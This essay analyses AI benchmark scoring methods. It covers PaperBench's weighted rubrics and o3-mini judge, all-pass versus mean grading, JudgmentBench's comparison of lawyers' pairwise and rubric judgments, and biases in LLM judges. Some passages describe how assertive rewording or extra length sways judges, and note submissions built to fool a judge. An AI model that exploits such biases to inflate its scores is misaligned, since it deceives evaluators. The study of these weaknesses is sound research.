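Suppose a paper has a main experiment (weight 3) and a side experiment (weight 1). Within the main experiment, correct code has weight 2, running it has weight 1 and matching the result has weight 1. Agent A writes correct code for the main experiment, but its script crashes and it never starts the side experiment. It gets 2/4, or 50%, for the main experiment and (3 × 50% + 1 × 0%) / 4 = 37.5% overall. Agent B skips the main experiment and fully replicates the side experiment, so it gets (3 × 0% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 25% overall.

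Agent A, whose program doesn't run, therefore scores higher than agent B, which replicated part of the paper. If the weights for code and results in the main experiment were swapped, A would fall to 19% and B would win. The ranking depends on someone's opinion of how much unexecuted code is worth.

For PaperBench, that opinion came from the benchmark's builders and the papers' authors. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors then checked it, often over several rounds. The weights are meant to reflect importance, not difficulty. The process took weeks per paper and is about as good as one could ask for. Still, Starace and colleagues concede that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid, and they do not claim that a replication scoring 30% is half as good as one scoring 60%.

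A criterion's weight in the final average also depends on the size of its rubric tree. Each paper counts equally, but the shortest rubric has 69 leaves and the longest has 1,963, so a typical criterion in the shortest counts about 28 times as much as one in the longest.

### How accurate PaperBench's judge is

Marking one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so PaperBench uses OpenAI's o3-mini language model as its judge. The judge grades each leaf using the paper, the criterion and the files that seem most relevant. Grading a submission this way cost about $66, compared with perhaps $1,200 for a human expert.

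To check the judge, Starace and colleagues marked five partial replications by hand and compared their verdicts with the judge's on each leaf. They report the judge's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and combines two rates: the share of the criteria it passed that deserved to pass, and the share of deserving criteria that it passed.

| Judge | All criteria | Code development | Execution | Result match |
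|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

o1 was hardly any better than o3-mini, at more than twelve times the price. o3-mini agreed with the human markers on 83% of verdicts. If chance agreement is the 48% that random guessing achieved, kappa is about 0.67, which is respectable, but o3-mini still got roughly one verdict in six wrong.

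Errors of this size do less damage here than under an all-pass rule, because one wrong verdict among hundreds barely moves a weighted average. But they don't cancel out, and a judge that wrongly accepted 17% of bad work would give 17% to a submission with nothing right in it. PaperBench's judge was evidently stricter than that with weak submissions, since Gemini 2.0 Flash got only 5% of the available credit for code and none for execution or results. Plausible but faulty code is harder to grade, and five submissions are too few to show how well the judge handles it. PaperBench calls for tests with submissions designed to fool a judge.

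### Credit for code that does not run

The judge was least accurate on the code criteria, and those are where the agents got nearly all their points. In the best standard run, which lasted 12 hours, o1 scored 24.4%. Split by type of criterion, the scores look like this:

| | Overall | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
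| Best of three human attempts (3 papers) | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The two models used slightly different scaffolds. Although o1 scored 24.4%, it replicated none of the results. The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the benchmark allowed twelve hours. Human attempts, by people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, also got most of their credit for code.

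Starace and colleagues included the code and execution criteria so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. If they had counted only matching results, nearly every agent would have scored zero and the benchmark could not have separated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-4o. That is a good reason to record partial credit but a weaker reason to include it in the headline score, because code that nobody has run may not work, and they acknowledge that reading it can't fully establish whether it does. They also released a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code. Its scores for o1 had a correlation of 0.48 with the full scores, so good marks for code were a poor guide to the rest.

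One remedy would be to give credit for code only if it runs. PaperBench's rubrics list criteria in rough order of dependence but don't record which criteria depend on which others, so a grader cannot apply this rule automatically. The simplest improvement is to publish the three columns next to the total.

These scores, including the 24.4%, are too old to show what agents can do today. On TasteVal, o1 has a compute multiplier of 0.07, while Opus 5.5 has one of 2.3, more than thirty times as high.

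### Averaging a rubric or requiring all of it

PaperBench averages its criteria, but an evaluator can also demand that an answer meet every one. The benchmark that Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, built at the data company Surge AI calculates both. Professionals in ten fields wrote 100 questions about real documents such as leases and insurance policies, each with its own rubric. If an answer meets k of a task's K criteria, then

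task score = k / K

all-pass result = 1 if k = K, and 0 otherwise

Averaging the first over all tasks gives the mean rubric score, and averaging the second gives the all-pass rate. The all-pass rate determines the models' ranking, and the mean is used for detailed analysis.

For example, one of their questions is to list, in order, the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes it out of the top five. An answer that misses the footnote can get the format and most of the companies right, and might score well on average, but the list is still wrong. The person who asked would have to check every entry to find the mistake, which is most of the work they wanted to avoid.

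An agent's mean score can be far higher than its all-pass rate. GDP.pdf has an average of 12.75 criteria per task. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, its mean score is 95%, but its all-pass rate is only about 0.95^12.75, or 52%.

Real failures are seldom independent. An agent that reads the wrong row of a table will probably miss several criteria at once, which, for a given mean score, leaves more of its other answers with no misses. Suppose every task has 13 criteria and the mean score is 95%. If each failed answer misses every criterion, 5% of answers fail and the all-pass rate is 95%. If each misses only one, 65% fail and the all-pass rate is 35%. Calculating either the mean or the all-pass rate from the other therefore requires knowing how the failures cluster.

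This makes the current results hard to interpret. In July 2026 the best model on GDP.pdf was GPT-5.6 Sol, with an all-pass rate of 30.7%. The leaderboard on Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* page now has GPT-6.1 Sol first with 35%, while Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a separate run of the same tasks, has Gemini 4 Neon first with 33.4%. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a 35% score is almost five points, and Surge AI sensibly lists at least its top seven entries as joint first. By the arithmetic above, an all-pass rate of 35% is compatible with a mean anywhere from 35% to about 95%, so the leading models may be narrowly missing a pass on most tasks or getting almost everything in them wrong.

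The rule also affects how a score compares with others. Surge AI notes that 30.7% was among the lowest capability scores OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The gap comes partly from the documents and partly from the rule, which requires a dozen things to be correct at once. The questions are also unusually hard, because Garre and colleagues kept only those on which at least two leading models had made a serious mistake.

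### Points for saying nothing

A mean score can give credit to a blank answer. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a successor to GDP.pdf, has 70 questions about spreadsheets, graded on 791 criteria. Many of the criteria forbid a particular mistake, and others apply only if the answer mentions a certain item. A blank answer makes no mistakes and mentions nothing, so it satisfies 263 criteria, or 33%. Its all-pass rate is zero because every rubric also has at least one criterion that requires the answer to contain something.

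Short answers benefit in the same way. One question was which codes on a set of medical forms identify patients who are housebound or have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra found only three of the eight codes for housebound patients, so a nurse using its answer would have missed some of these patients. It also didn't mention that one form has no field for arthritis. It still met four of the seven criteria, or 57%. One of the four required the list to have no incorrect housebound codes, which is easier to satisfy with a short list.

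An evaluator who wants a mean can remove the credit a blank answer gets by rescaling scores as RE-Bench does, with a blank answer at 0 and a perfect one at 1. If a blank answer's raw score is 33%, a raw mean of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 40%. Counting only objectives, as Artificial Analysis does for AutomationBench, serves the same purpose. Even then, the mean can be far above the strict pass rate, as it is on AutomationBench.

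A weakness of all-pass grading is that missing even a minor criterion fails the whole task. One GDP.xlsx question asks for the location and number of an electrical cabinet, which appear only in a diagram pasted into the workbook. One criterion requires the answer to identify the sheet where the location is found. An agent that gave the right cabinet but left out the sheet would apparently fail, much as SWE-bench fails correct patches because of a function's name. If the criteria were averaged instead, the agent would lose a few points. Before applying an all-pass rule, rubric writers should decide which criteria they would reject an answer for missing, and make the rest optional.

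When GDP.xlsx was released in September, Gemini 4 Argon had the best all-pass rate, at 38.3%. That figure excludes attempts that ran past the 60-minute limit but counts attempts that used up their 200 turns as blank answers. If a model tends to run out of time on the hardest spreadsheets, excluding those attempts will raise its score.

Either benchmark would be more useful if it also reported how many criteria failed answers typically miss. If an answer misses only one or two, a reviewer might fix it in minutes and a slightly better model might soon pass, but an answer that misses eight is no use even as a draft.

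## JudgmentBench: the same lawyers score and compare

A rubric only works if someone can write down in advance what a good answer contains, which is hard for something like a legal memo. An old alternative is to show a person two pieces of work and ask which is better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a theory of such choices in 1927. According to Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, he argued that people are better at comparing things than at judging them on an absolute scale. For example, most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier even if they can't say what either weighs.

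Exam researchers call this idea *comparative judgment*. Examiners pick the better essay in each of many pairs, and a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry turns their choices into a score for every essay. Walland and Benton told the examiners in their trial that a gut reaction was fine and that they should not re-mark the essays to decide.

### How a comparison removes severity

Some examiners are harsher than others. A simple model treats each score as a sum of three parts:

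score = quality + severity + noise

Severity is an examiner's habit of marking high or low, and it has the same effect on everything that person marks. Noise is whatever varies from one piece of work to the next, such as a lapse of attention. If one examiner marks both A and B, severity is part of both scores and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

score of A − score of B = (quality of A − quality of B) + (noise on A − noise on B)

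If two examiners mark one piece each, the difference in their severity remains.

Suppose A is better than B by 1 point, noise has a standard deviation of 1, and severity has a standard deviation of 1.5. If one examiner scores both, the difference in scores averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so A scores higher about 76% of the time. If a different examiner scores each, the standard deviation rises to √(1² + 1² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.55, and A scores higher about 65% of the time.

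A comparison always benefits from this cancellation because one person looks at both pieces of work, but a pair of scores from one person benefits just as much. So this model supports having the same person grade both pieces, but gives no reason for that person to compare them rather than score them.

Evidence from exams fits the model quite well. Benton and Gallacher studied 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018). Seventeen examiners had marked every essay, and other examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, about 13 times per essay. The comparisons predicted the students' results in other English assessments better than one examiner's marks did. Almost half of that advantage disappeared when Benton and Gallacher adjusted the marks for each examiner's average and spread.

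They then turned the marks into artificial comparisons by checking which of two essays an examiner had marked higher. These predicted the other results about as well as the real comparisons did. Benton and Gallacher concluded that comparative judgment works because it collects many judgments per essay and adjusts them statistically, not because people judge better when they compare. Comparing was also about four times as fast per essay, since a comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, while marking one essay took roughly 7 minutes.

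*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found evidence that people do judge better when they compare. In each of seven online experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 100 people either to give numerical answers or to pick the larger of two. They turned each person's numbers into an order, which removes differences in how severely people score. Comparing still produced fewer errors in all five experiments that had known answers. For distances between cities, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time, while people who gave numbers put the distances in the wrong order 46% of the time. The gap was much smaller for counting spelling mistakes, where the error rates were 40% and 46%.

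The two studies may disagree because examiners mark essays for a living, while few people have practice estimating distances in miles. Neither study shows what would happen if experts graded long professional documents.

### How the lawyers graded

Researchers at Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey released *JudgmentBench* in May 2026. It tests both scoring and comparison on legal work. Its 30 tasks come from Harvey's private collection and include rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favor and drafting questions for potential jurors. Each task has a rubric that legal experts wrote and other experts reviewed. The rubrics award points for substance, structure and style, and deduct points for faults such as invented facts. The graders were 51 practicing lawyers with a median of ten years' experience.

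To determine which method is more accurate, the researchers needed a correct ranking of the documents by quality. Real legal work rarely provides one, and court results are a poor guide because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 write all the documents, instructing it to produce *excellent*, *good* or *intermediate* work on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had reviewed several ways of creating these differences in quality and considered this one realistic.

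The grading then went as follows:

1. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each of the three levels, drawn from 50 versions per level.
2. The lawyer either scored all three documents with the rubric or picked the better document in each of the three possible pairs. Ties were not allowed in the comparisons.
3. On the next task, the lawyer switched to the other method. Every lawyer was therefore meant to alternate between methods, but nobody used both on the same task.

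This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 judgments for each level, and for each pair of levels, in every task.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |

The *win rate* is the share of pairs in which an individual lawyer put the document from the higher level ahead, with tied rubric scores counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The *rank correlation* pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task and compares the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. A perfect match gives 1, swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5, a complete reversal gives −1, and random orders average 0.

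Comparisons did better on both measures, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 0.067 to 0.186 for the difference in win rate and 0.494 to 1.021 for the difference in rank correlation.

The time saving depends partly on having only three documents, which make three pairs. Ten documents make 45 pairs, so comparing them all would take about 86 minutes at these speeds, while scoring them would take 47. An evaluator with many documents has to compare a sample of the pairs.

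### How a modest edge grows when pooled

Lawyers comparing two documents contradicted the intended order about a third of the time (a win rate of 0.669), yet pooling those same judgments produced a nearly perfect order.

If 17 lawyers vote independently on a pair and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance. Majority voting therefore widens the gap in accuracy from 13 percentage points to 29.

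The actual results were close to this. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 30, in which the pooled judgments put each pair of levels in the intended order:

| Pair of levels | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 | 18 |
| Excellent above good | 25 | 16 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 29 | 17 |

Over all 90 pairs, comparisons were right 91% of the time and rubric scores 57%. Tossing a coin would get about 15 tasks right in each row, and none of the rubric results differs from that by a statistically significant amount.

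The assumption that lawyers vote independently also seems reasonable. Two lawyers who vote independently and are each right 66.9% of the time would agree 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of the time. Pairs of lawyers who judged the same two levels of the same task agreed 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the documents.

The 0.908 is therefore relevant to someone who can collect many judgments, such as a benchmark's builder. When one partner picks the better of two drafts, accuracy is closer to 67%, so the win rate is the relevant figure.

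Pooling removes only errors that differ from one lawyer to the next. If such errors were the only problem with the rubric scores, pooling about 300 lawyers per pair would bring them to the same 93%. But if a rubric gives more points to the weaker document even when everyone applies it perfectly, adding lawyers will only make the wrong answer more certain.

### Why the rubric scores did badly

Differences in the lawyers' severity can't explain the gap. Each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three documents for the task, so a harsh lawyer was harsh on all three. Under the severity model, scoring should therefore do as well as comparing.

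A more likely reason is that the criteria seldom distinguished between the levels. The researchers compared the points that documents at different levels received on each criterion that awards points, and about three quarters of these comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate documents, the excellent one got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer points 10.5% of the time. On a rubric with 13 such criteria, which is about the average length, the excellent document would be expected to win on 1.8 criteria and lose on 1.4. That lead is less than half a criterion, so one scoring mistake could easily erase it.

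The rubrics also vary a lot in length. One has 26 criteria, but the rubric for a question about which form to file for a contested shareholder vote has only two, and any competent answer might meet both.

The rubrics were at least partly aimed at the right things. For five of them, the researchers matched each criterion to the six dimensions they had varied, and 80% of the criteria fitted one, mostly completeness. This focus on completeness may be part of the problem, because a criterion for whether a memo mentions a risk can give the same point for a passing remark and for a careful analysis. Deductions made little difference. Without them, the pooled scores would have put excellent above intermediate in 19 tasks instead of 17.

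The results are therefore stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. *JudgmentBench* also acknowledges that another set of rubrics might do better. Its documents and judgments are public, so anyone can write another set and test it.

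The data give little support to another explanation, that experienced lawyers recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that they can't easily list. In comparisons, lawyers with seven years' experience or less had a win rate of about 0.74, compared with 0.557 for those with 20 years or more. If comparing drew on expertise that rubrics miss, the most senior lawyers should have gained the most from it, but they gained only five points over rubric scoring, the least of any group. That group had only seven lawyers, so this is far from conclusive, and they may have had sound reasons to disagree with the intended order.

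### Length and quality

The most serious objection is that the better documents were also longer. The median excellent document was about twice as long as the intermediate one for the same task. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the document from the higher level was longer, so someone who always picked the longer document would have had a nearly perfect score.

The lawyers evidently didn't do that, since their win rate was only 66.9%. But many of them probably skimmed. Benton and Gallacher's examiners read about 300 words a minute, and at that speed a lawyer could read fewer than 600 words in 1.9 minutes. In half of the comparisons, the difference in length alone was about 600 words or more. The lawyers would have recognized some documents from an earlier pair, but 1.9 minutes is still very little time for a careful reading.

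To measure the effect of length, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent document stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one at the same quality setting. The new version was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,600 words and the weaker one 800, the new version had about 2,400.

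The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time. If length had no influence, that figure should have stayed about the same. If length were the whole explanation, it should have flipped to 29.7%. It fell to 43.7%, which is about two thirds of the way. The researchers put this in a small model, where Q is the part of the advantage that stays with the excellent document and L is the part that goes with length:

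before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

With length balanced, the model implies a win rate of 57%, not much better than the 54.2% for rubric scores. At 57%, a majority of 17 votes would be right only about 72% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to comparative judgment, because length may have helped the rubric scores too. Nobody scored the new documents with the rubrics, so there is no length-balanced figure for rubric scores.

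Some of the 66% may also reflect better quality rather than a bias toward length. A longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, and completeness was one of the six dimensions. An intermediate memo that grows from 800 words to 2,400 may gain missing analysis or only padding. If it gains analysis, a lawyer who now prefers it could be right. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, because changing the length probably changed the quality as well.

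Even so, this greatly weakens the main result. Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than these rubrics did, but perhaps only a third of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was unrelated to length. An evaluator who uses comparisons should check how often the longer output wins, and ideally have graders compare some outputs of similar length.

The same problem affects the results for language models. The researchers had eight models grade the documents by both methods, and all eight did better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 0.890 when comparing, far above the lawyers' 0.669. Language model judges often favor long answers, and here choosing the longer one would nearly always have led to the intended choice, so the higher win rate may not reflect better legal judgment.

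GPT-5.4's rubric scores did worse than chance, with a win rate of 0.427, largely because of deductions. On average, it gave the excellent documents more points than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent documents scored slightly lower overall. A longer document contains more statements that a strict grader can object to.

### Constructed levels and real differences

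Nagl also objects that the three levels raised or lowered all six dimensions together. Real answers tend to be better in some respects and worse in others. One memo may spot an issue that another misses but explain it badly, and a rubric can record both facts.

The researchers tested a version of this objection with documents that had mixed settings, such as excellent precision with only intermediate nuance. On 1,500 pairs, GPT-5.4 had a win rate of 0.58 when comparing and 0.45 when scoring. Comparing had about the same advantage as it did for neighboring levels in the original documents. The check is useful, but no lawyers took part.

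Evidence from real student work is less favorable to comparison. Nagl describes a study in which GPT-5 graded 205 answers from four US law school exams using the professor's rubric. Comparing answers in pairs with that rubric matched the professor's grades no better than scoring them did. The study doesn't contradict the lawyers' results, since it involved one model and used the professor's grades as the standard, but it suggests that scoring can work as well as comparison when the rubric is good.

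### What a rubric adds to a preference

Despite their results, the researchers recommend keeping rubrics, because a rubric can show why one document is better while a comparison gives only a preference. If lawyers prefer the old version of a contract-drafting tool in 60% of pairs, the developer knows that something has gone wrong but not what. Rubric scores might show that the new version repeatedly omits termination dates, which the developer can fix.

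A rubric also lets other people check the grade, since they can look at a criterion, find the relevant passage and disagree. This matters most when the grade has consequences for someone. Nagl points out that German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grades, which a preference alone doesn't supply. A student's rank may also fall when stronger students join the group, even though the student's work is the same.

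These benefits depend on each criterion being accurate, which the study didn't test directly. When several lawyers scored the same document, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If two lawyers disagree about whether a memo identifies a risk, the score on that point is less useful to the developer than it appears.

The researchers also suggest combining the two methods, either by giving graders a rubric to guide their comparisons or by deriving a rubric afterward from the differences between preferred and rejected documents. The second option seems especially promising here because it would help avoid criteria on which nearly every document gets the same score.

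For now, some legal benchmarks are moving toward comparison. Guha (2026) introduces LegalBench2, which ranks responses by experts' pairwise preferences, on the grounds that legal work is usually better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about it. That argument is convincing for a negotiation strategy but less so for a filing deadline, since a memo that gives the wrong date is wrong however well it is written.

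These findings may not carry over to agents. All the documents in *JudgmentBench* came from one model, which received a prompt and some relevant excerpts and wrote an answer. It didn't search for sources, use software or change any records, so the lawyers had only the text to grade.

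## Language models as judges: experiments on scoring and comparing

All eight language models that graded the *JudgmentBench* documents did better at comparing than at scoring, but this may be because they favored longer documents. Four other studies tested judges in both formats, and their results conflict.

### Confident wording and flipped preferences

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested how easily style distracts a judge. Four models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, judged pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and was told to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The judges then judged each pair again.

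When the judges compared the two answers directly, they preferred the originally losing answer about 35% of the time after it was rewritten. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores flipped only 9% of the time. Larger judges were no more resistant to the rewriting than smaller ones.

A flip shows that the judge was inconsistent, but not which of its two verdicts was wrong. A second test could identify wrong verdicts because each prompt set three formatting rules, such as the number of paragraphs, and a program could check whether an answer followed them. The judges had to consider only these rules. At first, they usually identified the better answer, whether they scored answers or compared them. When the weaker answer sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two of the rules,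 while scoring stayed about as accurate.

Tripathi and colleagues also made the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench sound more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the Elo rankings when the judge compared answers, and less when it scored them. A developer could get the same benefit by training a model to write more assertively.

All four judges are weak by today's standards, so the 35% may not apply to current models.

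### Unstable winners

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 tasks, each with two good answers. Each model compared every pair of answers 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale.

On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. For half of the pairs, the rate was about 5% or less, but for more than a quarter it exceeded 20%. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict only 44% of the time. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparison produces confident winners even when the answers differ little or not at all in quality.

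This may be true, but the data don't show that scoring is steadier than comparing. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.6, or 0.85. If two answers' true average scores differed by 0.36 points, the answer with the lower average would still score higher about a third of the time, ignoring ties. The answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to show a difference. Nobody had established which answer was better, so a consistent preference could reflect good judgment or a consistent bias.

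Repeating the same prompt and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. On average, a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the judges' output also helped, cutting the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and repeating the same prompt can't reveal this sensitivity to wording.

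### When scores bunch together

An experiment in Yu (2026), *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, supports comparing over scoring. Yu studies how to train a program when the only feedback is which of two attempts went better. In the experiment, a program steers a simulated spacecraft onto a landing pad. Yu turned 2,046 stretches of flight into short text descriptions and had two Gemini models score them from 0 to 10 or compare them in pairs. The simulator's reward determined the correct order. In the table, a tie counts as half right.

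| Judge | Accuracy when scoring | Accuracy when comparing | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash is the stronger model, but it scored less accurately because it used so little of the scale. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. If half the pairs tied and counted as 50%, Flash must have been right on about 61% of the rest to reach 55.3% overall. So when the two scores in a pair differed, they were not much less accurate than Flash's comparisons, and ties explain much of the gap.

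Even 66% is not impressive, but some of the disagreement came from a rule missing from the judges' instructions. The judges often disagreed with the simulator about landers that had run out of time. Most of these were already standing still on the pad, and the simulator withheld the landing bonus only because their engines were still firing slightly.

### Good correlation, poor choices

People often use a judge to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many evaluators would consider acceptable. To see whether they led to good choices, Landesberg calculated

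recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks)

where each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. A judge no better than chance gets 0%, and a perfect one gets 100%. GPT-5 got 21%.

Suppose every answer to an easy prompt deserves about 90 and every answer to a hard one about 40. A judge that scored only the difficulty of the prompt would correlate very well with the reference scores but couldn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs tied.

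Comparison recovered much of the missing information when there were only two answers. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. When GPT-5's scores tied but the reference scores differed, the comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect.

With four answers, however, comparing all six pairs did worse than scoring. Recovery was 12% with comparisons and 26% with scores for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 69% and 80% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and Landesberg suggests only that comparing helps when the individual comparisons are accurate enough. A better judge may matter more than a different format. On a shared set of 500 prompts, recovery from scores alone ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2.

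A judge's measured performance also depends on the test answers. Including a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling good answers apart. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on outputs about as similar to each other as those it will grade.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is that the right verdict was sometimes a tie. Tripathi and colleagues tested their judges on pairs of answers that were equal in quality and differed only in style. The scores correctly tied 85–93% of the time, while direct comparisons tied only 2–7% of the time. In the experiments by Yu and Landesberg, most pairs differed in quality, so a tie lost information. Judges tend to miss small differences when they score outputs separately, and to notice them, even when they are irrelevant,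 when they compare outputs directly.

Allowing ties doesn't do much to prevent this. Tripathi's judges could declare a tie, as could GPT-5 in Landesberg's comparisons, and they rarely did.

Picking the wrong winner between two nearly equal attempts does little harm if the errors are random, because each agent benefits from about half of them. Yu trained landing programs on comparisons with about a quarter of the verdicts reversed. The final score fell only from 262 to 258 when the errors were concentrated among nearly equal attempts, but it fell to 70 when they were spread over all pairs.

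Errors that favor one agent's style are more serious. Suppose two agents do equally good work on 60 of 100 tasks and each does better on 20 of the other 40. If the judge always prefers the more assertive agent when the work is equal, that agent will win 80 to 20.

### Position bias and self-preference

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders. A simple model shows what this achieves. Suppose that the judge picks whichever output comes first with probability b, and otherwise prefers A with probability q. A's chance of winning is

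(1 − b)q + b when A comes first

(1 − b)q when A comes second

With q = 0.7 and b = 0.3, these are 79% and 49%. The average is 64%, so neither agent gets an unfair advantage, but A's measured lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 100. An evaluator should therefore also report how often the verdict changes with the order. One cautious rule is to record a tie whenever it changes.

The best evidence on real agents comes from *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work with simulated users. A judge compared agents in both orders on five aspects of their work. On the quality of the end result, Claude Opus 4.7's average advantage over Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.39 in one order and 0.35 in the other. The order effect, half the difference, was 0.02. It was no more than 0.04 on any aspect, or in a second test that compared two runs of the same model.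 The judge also had a written review of each agent's work, which may have made its verdicts more consistent, and individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the averages.

*AgentLens* also tested *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor models from its own family. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same 157 comparisons between an agent running GPT-5.5 and one running Sonnet 4.6. They chose different winners 23% of the time. In 18% of all comparisons each judge preferred its own family's agent, and in 5% each preferred the other's. If family made no difference, these two figures should be about equal. The effect was strongest for how pleasant the agent was to work with, where each judge preferred its own family's agent in all 11 disagreements.

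Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so self-preference mainly affected close calls. Swapping the order in which the agents are presented doesn't reduce this bias, and scoring them separately may not either, since a judge can favor a familiar style without seeing an alternative. Using a judge from a third model family is a better solution.

Position bias and self-preference are easy to confuse. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored answer A on 21 of 29 tasks and attributes this to A's position. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, and Yagubyan also describes the order as random. Self-preference could therefore explain the result, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

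### Cycles

Scores always produce an order, because if A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. Comparisons can go in circles. Suppose a judge prefers whichever of two reports is better on most of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Report A beats report B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so no report is the best.

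Tripathi and colleagues found that a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples. A few cycles hardly affect a ranking of agents over hundreds of tasks, but they are a problem for someone choosing one of three drafts.

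### The cost of comparing

Comparing every pair of n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or n(n − 1) if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, use several judges, so they multiply this by the number of judges. For 20 agents on 100 tasks, one judge would make 19,000 comparisons, or 38,000 with both orders. Scoring would take 2,000 calls, and the judge would read one output per call instead of two.

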